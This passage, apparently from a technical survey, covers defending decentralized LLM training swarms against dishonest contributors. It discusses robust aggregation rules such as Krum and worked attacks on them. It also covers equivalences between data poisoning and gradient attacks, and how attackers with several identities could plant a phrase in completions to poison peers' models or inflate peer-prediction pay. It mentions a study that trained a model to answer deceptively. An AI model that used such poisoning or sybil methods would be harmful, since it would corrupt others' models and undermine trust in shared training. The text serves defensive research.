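A network can pay contributors for how much they improve the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, which Templar ran on Bittensor to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Its contributors sent numerical updates to the model instead of text. To score an update $\Delta$, a validator measured how much a small step in its direction reduced the model's prediction error $L$ on randomly chosen data $D$:

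$$\text{score}=L(\theta,D)-L(\theta-\beta\Delta,D)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\beta$ for the size of the step. The scores varied a lot from round to round, and validators could compare only five contributors at a time. Lidin and colleagues therefore used them only to rank the contributors, and fed the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system of the kind that games use for players. The model learnt from the 15 contributors with the highest overall scores.

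Contributors could still try to earn a good score by copying someone else's update, or by registering several times and submitting the same one. Gauntlet assigned each contributor its own training data and checked whether the contributor's update improved the model more on that data than on other data. A copied update would show no such difference. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the same system at a larger scale, for a model with 72 billion parameters. Contributors received a negative score if their updates improved the model more on random data than on their assigned data.

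Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring might miss malicious behaviour, and that a contributor could send one bad update before its score fell. They limited the damage by scaling all updates to the same size before combining them.

A text-sharing swarm could do something similar by training a trial copy of the model on one node's completions and testing it on separate questions. This would take far more compute than scoring the answers, and it would catch useless samples better than poisoned ones. In Blagoev and colleagues' experiments, the planted phrase barely reduced the honest nodes' rewards, so a node that spread it could have received nearly full pay. A false sum would lower the score only if the test questions called for that sum.

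### Paying for answers that help predict others

On open-ended tasks, no program can measure whether an answer is right. Peer prediction instead pays people for reports that help predict other people's reports. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which summarises the original 2005 method of Miller and others, honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. This requires participants to share the same assumptions about how their information is related. There are other equilibria, and contributors who all send uninformative reports may earn as much as honest ones.

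Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied the idea to generated text. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one contributor's answer $A_t$ with and without seeing another contributor's answer $A_s$. The second contributor's score is

$$\log\Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\log\Pr(A_t)$$

averaged over all the answers it could help predict. If seeing $A_s$ raises the probability of $A_t$ from 20 to 60 per cent, the score is about 1.1. If it lowers the probability to 10 per cent, the score is about −0.7.

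The expert can be much weaker than the contributors. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. With an expert of only 135 million parameters, the model regained most of its lost accuracy and did better than it did with a 7-billion-parameter judge that rated answers directly. They suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on the answer it is shown, which increases the difference between a helpful answer and a misleading one.

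The scores are much less reliable for single samples. When Qiu and colleagues compared an honest and a deceptive version of the same model, the honest answer scored higher on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, depending on the models. Scores averaged over whole subjects correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) but negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). Peer prediction therefore seems better suited to rating a contributor over many answers than to filtering its individual samples. It also uses more compute than a judge. Qiu and colleagues estimate 20 to 80 GPU-hours for 37,000 questions and two contributors, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge rating one model.

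False identities are a serious threat to this method. With four contributors and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest contributors, but deceivers scored better once they made up half the group. The method withstood deception better with a much smaller expert, although results were mixed when three of the four contributors were deceptive. In a swarm where creating identities takes little effort, one party could easily control half the contributors.

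A planted phrase could increase an attacker's pay. Suppose the expert initially gives each of the phrase's five tokens a probability of one in 1,000. Once it has processed one answer containing the phrase, it may give the phrase a much higher probability in the next, which could add up to 34.5 to the score for every other answer that contains it. An attacker with several identities could collect this bonus from its own answers. If honest models learnt the phrase, their answers would add to the bonus. Qiu and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, and their guarantees cover contributors who deceive alone but not groups that collude.

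## What can be guaranteed when some contributors are dishonest

A theorem can cover every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks that no experiment has tried. Such theorems exist for machines that exchange numerical updates to a model and for learners that combine datasets from several sources. None of the theorems discussed here covers completions shared for GRPO training, mostly because honest nodes in a text-sharing swarm differ more from one another than the proofs allow.

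### Robust averaging

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) studies a central server that trains one model with $n$ workers. In each round, every worker computes an update, a list of numbers for changing the model's weights, and the server combines the updates. Up to $f$ workers are "Byzantine", meaning they can send anything, know what the others are sending, and work together.

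Averaging fails against a single such worker. If there are five workers and the dishonest one wants the average to be $U$, it sends $5U$ minus the sum of the other four updates. Blanchard and colleagues proved that every fixed weighted sum has the same weakness, and proposed a different rule, called Krum:

1. The server computes the squared distance from each update to every other update.
2. For each update, it adds up the $n-f-2$ smallest of these distances. The sum is the update's score.
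3. It applies the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

When one of five workers is dishonest, each score is the sum of two squared distances. The example below uses a model with a single weight.

| Worker | Update | Two smallest squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Honest | 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
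| Honest | 1.3 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Dishonest | −20 | 436.81 + 441 | 877.81 |

The average is −3.14, which would move the weight in the wrong direction. Krum chooses 1.0.

Krum guarantees that the update it chooses points, on average, in roughly the right direction. This requires $2f+2<n$, where $f$ of the $n$ workers are dishonest, so tolerating one dishonest worker takes at least five workers. The guarantee would not cover Blagoev and colleagues' swarm, which had one attacker among four nodes. One party can also exceed any such limit by joining under many identities.

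The proof also assumes that honest updates are independent estimates of the same correct update, with small errors. For five workers and one attacker, the formula requires the typical error to be less than about 24 per cent of the correct update's length. Workers can reduce their errors by using more data, but halving the error takes four times as many samples.

### Attacks on Krum and the current bounds

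If honest updates vary more than this, an attacker can succeed with a modest lie. Suppose the honest workers send −0.6, 0.2, 1.5 and 3.0, which average 1.025, and the attacker sends −0.2. The attacker's update falls between two honest ones and gets the lowest score, 0.32, so Krum selects it and moves the weight in the wrong direction. Plain averaging would have given 0.78.

*Fall of Empires* (2019) describes a general attack of this kind. All the dishonest workers send the same update, a small multiple of the honest average with its sign reversed. Identical updates have no distance between them, which lowers their scores. The paper proves that, with enough honest workers, Krum can choose the reversed update when $n-2f=3$, the smallest margin that Krum allows. The attackers need to know the honest updates. The result does not contradict Krum's guarantee, which assumes that honest updates vary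 little.

The size of modern models gives attackers another opening, because Krum compares updates only by the total distance between them. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, equal small errors in every weight add up to a distance about 38,700 times the error in one weight. An attacker could change a single weight by that whole distance and still be no further from the honest updates than they are from each other.

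A common variant, MultiKrum, averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. It usually works better than Krum in experiments, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied one. They measure a rule by its worst case:

$$\kappa^*=\max\ \frac{\text{squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average}}{\text{variance of the honest updates}}$$

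No rule can achieve a value below $f/(n-2f)$. The following values come from their formulas for five workers, one of them dishonest.

| Rule | Worst case is at least | Worst case is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.33 | – |
| Krum | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| MultiKrum, averaging four updates | 1.3 | 4.4 |

The ranges overlap, so they don't show which rule is better for five workers. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) had already proved an upper bound of 8 for a slightly modified Krum that tolerates any dishonest minority. Bareilles and colleagues analyse essentially the same version.

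The minimum for any rule rises steeply as the dishonest share approaches half. With 100 workers, it is 0.125 if 10 are dishonest and 2 if 40 are. As long as honest updates differ, no rule for combining updates can entirely remove the attackers' influence.

### Why these rules do not carry over to text

A server can't average two solutions to a word problem the way it averages two updates. The nearest equivalent would be to discard solutions whose rewards are outliers, but Blagoev and colleagues reject this because a model that is still learning a task needs its few unusually successful completions.

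In a group of 12 with one correct completion, that completion's reward is 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. A rule that discards rewards more than three standard deviations from the mean would remove it and leave 11 zeros, from which the model learns nothing. If one of the other 11 completions were poisoned but also had the correct answer, both rewards would be only 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the rule would keep both completions.

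A node could instead compute the update that each peer's completions would cause in its own model, and apply Krum to those updates. But if every completion a peer sends has failed, that peer's update is zero. If this happens to three of five peers, their updates are identical and get the lowest possible score, so Krum would choose one of them and ignore any peer that had solved a problem.

Updates are easier to compare under horizontal sharing, where they all come from the same questions, than under vertical sharing, where honest updates also differ because the questions differ. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case of this problem in systems that split one model across machines. Each machine computes a different part of the model, so there are no comparable values to check for outliers.

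### False updates and poisoned data

A rule that could withstand any update could also withstand any text, because training on text produces an update. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved the less obvious result that, for a particular kind of learning, an attacker restricted to sending data can do as much harm as one that sends arbitrary updates.

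In one setting, each user trains a personal model on local data, and a penalty ties all the personal models to one shared model. If a dishonest user can steer the shared model to a target by sending false updates that settle down over time, they can also bring it as close to that target as they like by choosing the right dataset and computing honestly on it. The converse also holds. Recomputing a contributor's updates from its data therefore would not protect the shared model in this setting.

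The theorem assumes that:

- each user's loss, the measure of error that training minimises, is convex, which means that it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck;
- the size of the training steps is constant;
- the penalty takes one of several standard forms;
- a user who supplies enough honest data eventually obtains the personal model they want, whatever the others send.

The limits known for false updates also apply to poisoned data. No algorithm can guarantee a good shared model if at least half the users are dishonest. With $F$ dishonest users out of $N$, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest difference between the models that honest users want. If one user in four is dishonest, this limit is a third of that difference.

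Farhadkhani and colleagues also built a practical attack on a classifier of handwritten digits. The shared model was trained by ten honest users, with 6,000 images each, and one dishonest user, who needed only about 2,000 fabricated examples to make it label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. When the penalty limited how much each user could influence the shared model, an attack with false updates failed.

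A swarm node could use a similar limit by computing a separate update for each peer and shortening any that was too long. This would bound the damage per round without any assumption about honest peers, but small changes in the same direction could add up over SAPO's 2,000 rounds.

The equivalence theorem does not cover language models. Farhadkhani and colleagues explain that deep neural networks generally violate its assumptions, partly because different sets of weights can compute the same function. The theorem essentially applies if training changes only the last layer, but GRPO in these swarms changes much more of the model.

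*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) provides experimental evidence for larger networks. The attack starts from a harmful update and searches for images that would produce a similar one. Poisoning as little as 1 per cent of the data reduced an image classifier to random guessing. Poisoned images were less effective overall than false updates, but they could cause equally severe damage.

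The attacker in that experiment knew the model's current weights and could send new images at every step. Members of a homogeneous swarm also know the current weights and have nearly the same opportunity. But an image's pixels can take almost any value, whereas a completion consists of whole tokens and earns a reward only if its answer is correct. The experiment therefore does not show that an attacker could reproduce an arbitrary harmful update with text.

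### Many sources or one pool

Knowing who sent each sample can make learning possible where it would otherwise fail. In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) considered $N$ sources with $m$ samples each. An attacker controls a share $\alpha < 1/2$ of the sources and can change their samples at will. All honest samples come from the same distribution.

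Even when some sources are dishonest, a learner can provably approach the best possible error as the number of samples per source grows, for every class of models to which the standard guarantees of learning theory apply. For each pair of sources, the learner measures the largest difference in average loss that any model in the class could have between the two datasets. It keeps a source if this difference is small for at least half of the other sources. Each source it keeps must then resemble at least one honest source, so training on it does little harm.

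This fails if the learner first merges all the samples. For every method that trains on the merged pool, there are a distribution and an attacker for which the error exceeds

$$\frac{\alpha}{8(1-\alpha)}$$

with a probability above 5 per cent, even though a perfect model exists. With one corrupted source in four, that is an error of about 4 per cent, and additional data does not reduce it.

Adding more sources doesn't solve the problem either. If the share of corrupted sources stays the same, the error can approach zero only if each source supplies more samples. For example, if a swarm grows from 100 to 1,000 nodes and a quarter of them are still dishonest, it would still need more samples from each node to bring the error toward zero.

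Konstantinov and colleagues conclude that honest parties can benefit from sharing even when some participants are malicious. If the statistical error falls with the square root of the number of samples, then, ignoring logarithmic terms, their theorem's guaranteed error with sharing is $1/\sqrt{k}+3\alpha$ times the usual guarantee for learning alone, where $k$ is the number of honest sources. The guarantee therefore supports their conclusion when this factor is below 1.

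| Sources | Corrupted | Guaranteed error, relative to learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.87 |

With four sources, the guarantee is weaker than for learning alone. Sharing might still help in practice, because the guarantees are only upper limits on the error. But the theorem guarantees a clear benefit only when the corrupted fraction is small.

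A SAPO node that draws from a common pool without recording the senders has the same disadvantage as the merged learner. Recording the senders would not be enough to apply the theorem, because no practical procedure can compare two datasets under every possible setting of a language model's weights. Konstantinov and colleagues deliberately leave computational requirements out of their analysis.

The theorem's guarantee also covers only what the loss measures. If the loss counts only wrong final answers, an attacker can make the model write "Hail to the Thief" before every correct solution without causing any excess error, so the attack can succeed while the guarantee holds.

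### When honest data is in the minority

If most of the data is dishonest, a learner may be unable to tell which part to believe. Suppose it receives 90 measurements, with 30 near 0, 30 near 10 and 30 near 20, and only one of these groups is honest. Each group is as plausible as the others.

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) showed that learning is sometimes possible without an honest majority. They obtained positive results in two settings. In list-decodable learning, the learner returns a short list of answers, such as 0, 10 and 20, at least one of which should be close to the truth. In semi-verified learning, the learner also has a few samples known to come from the honest distribution. A single verified measurement of 11 would suggest that 10 is the right answer.

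According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), the verified samples can be far fewer than the quantities to estimate, because they are only used to choose from a list of candidate estimates. But earlier algorithms could produce only rough candidates, so the final estimate was rough too.

A swarm node might apply this idea by training several candidate models on different groups of peers' samples and then testing them on trusted data. This would multiply the compute needed for training. The node would also need trusted examples of complete solutions, not just questions with known answers, because a model that had learnt a harmless-looking phrase could still get the highest score on the answers alone.

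### Can a node trust its own rollouts?

The theory requires trusted samples from the distribution the node wants to learn. A node's own rollouts don't meet this requirement, even though no stranger wrote them, because they show only what the node can already do. If it solves a question 5 per cent of the time, it needs 20 attempts on average to produce one correct example.

A node's own rollouts also stop being independent evidence once it has trained on peers' samples. If it refreshed its trusted set after learning a planted phrase, it would treat the phrase as normal. It could save a trusted set before joining the swarm, but that set would become less representative as the model improved.

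A saved set is useful for some comparisons. If a phrase appears in none of 100 saved completions, the node can be 95 per cent confident that its own model originally used the phrase in less than 3 per cent of completions. A peer that used it in every completion would stand out. So would a peer that used a useful new method of solving a problem, and the node would still have to judge whether the difference was harmful.

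Worked solutions from a public dataset are often a better reference because they show correct reasoning on questions the node can't yet solve. However, the judge used by Blagoev and colleagues found a few mistakes in the GSM8K solutions.

### Honest nodes that differ in skill

Majority rules treat a node's distance from most others as a sign of dishonesty, which is unreliable when honest nodes run different models. Suppose four honest nodes solve 20, 25, 30 and 70 per cent of the questions, and an attacker adjusts its rate to 27 per cent. A filter that keeps every node within ten percentage points of at least half the others would accept the attacker and exclude the best honest node.

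Differences between the questions also matter. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao showing that when sources have different questions but agree on the right answers, a learner can robustly fit a separate model for each source, but not one model for all of them. This suggests that SAPO, in which each node trains its own model, may be easier to protect in this respect than a system with one central model, although Qiao's result concerns yes-or-no classification.

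### Letting each node score its neighbours

A node can avoid relying on the crowd by judging each answer itself. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, use this approach in Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), a method for groups of language models that answer questions together. Each model, or agent, writes an answer and gives it a score between 0 and 1. It then repeats the following steps for a fixed number of rounds:

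1. It sends its answer to its neighbours in the network.
2. It scores the neighbours' answers itself and ignores any confidence they claim.
3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards up to $F$ of the lowest.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, and revises or keeps its own.

The guarantee assumes that each reliable agent has at most $F$ unreliable neighbours, and that the network is $(F+1)$-robust. A network is $(F+1)$-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $F+1$ or more neighbours outside it. A network of seven agents all connected to each other meets this condition for $F=3$. If they are split into groups of three and four, for example, each agent in the smaller group has four neighbours outside it.

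Under these conditions, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. Discarding messages also can't split the network into isolated parts. Neither property guarantees a correct answer, because the scores come from the agent's own model, which may be wrong.

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT, which relies on the confidence each agent reports. The attackers always claimed full confidence. The table shows the accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after six rounds, with all seven agents connected.

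| Mathematics questions | Strong agents' model | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the MATH dataset | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

In the first three tests, four strong agents worked with two weaker honest ones and one attacker. In the last, they faced three attackers. SAC prevented the collapse seen with CP-WBFT, but in three of the four tests the strong agents would have done better by ignoring their neighbours. The weaker agents usually gained. With seven agents and six rounds, SAC needs 91 model calls, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

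The attackers replayed answers from a weak model and did not try to write text that would deceive the scorer. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and so persist in its own error.

In SAC, agents answer questions without training, so their weights stay fixed and a bad answer affects only the current question. In a swarm, the model would learn from whatever it accepted, and the changed model would then score the next completions. An agent that scores correctness would also have little reason to discard a poisoned completion, since its answer is correct. Self-judging performed poorly in Blagoev and colleagues' tests because the models got no feedback on which completions were malicious.
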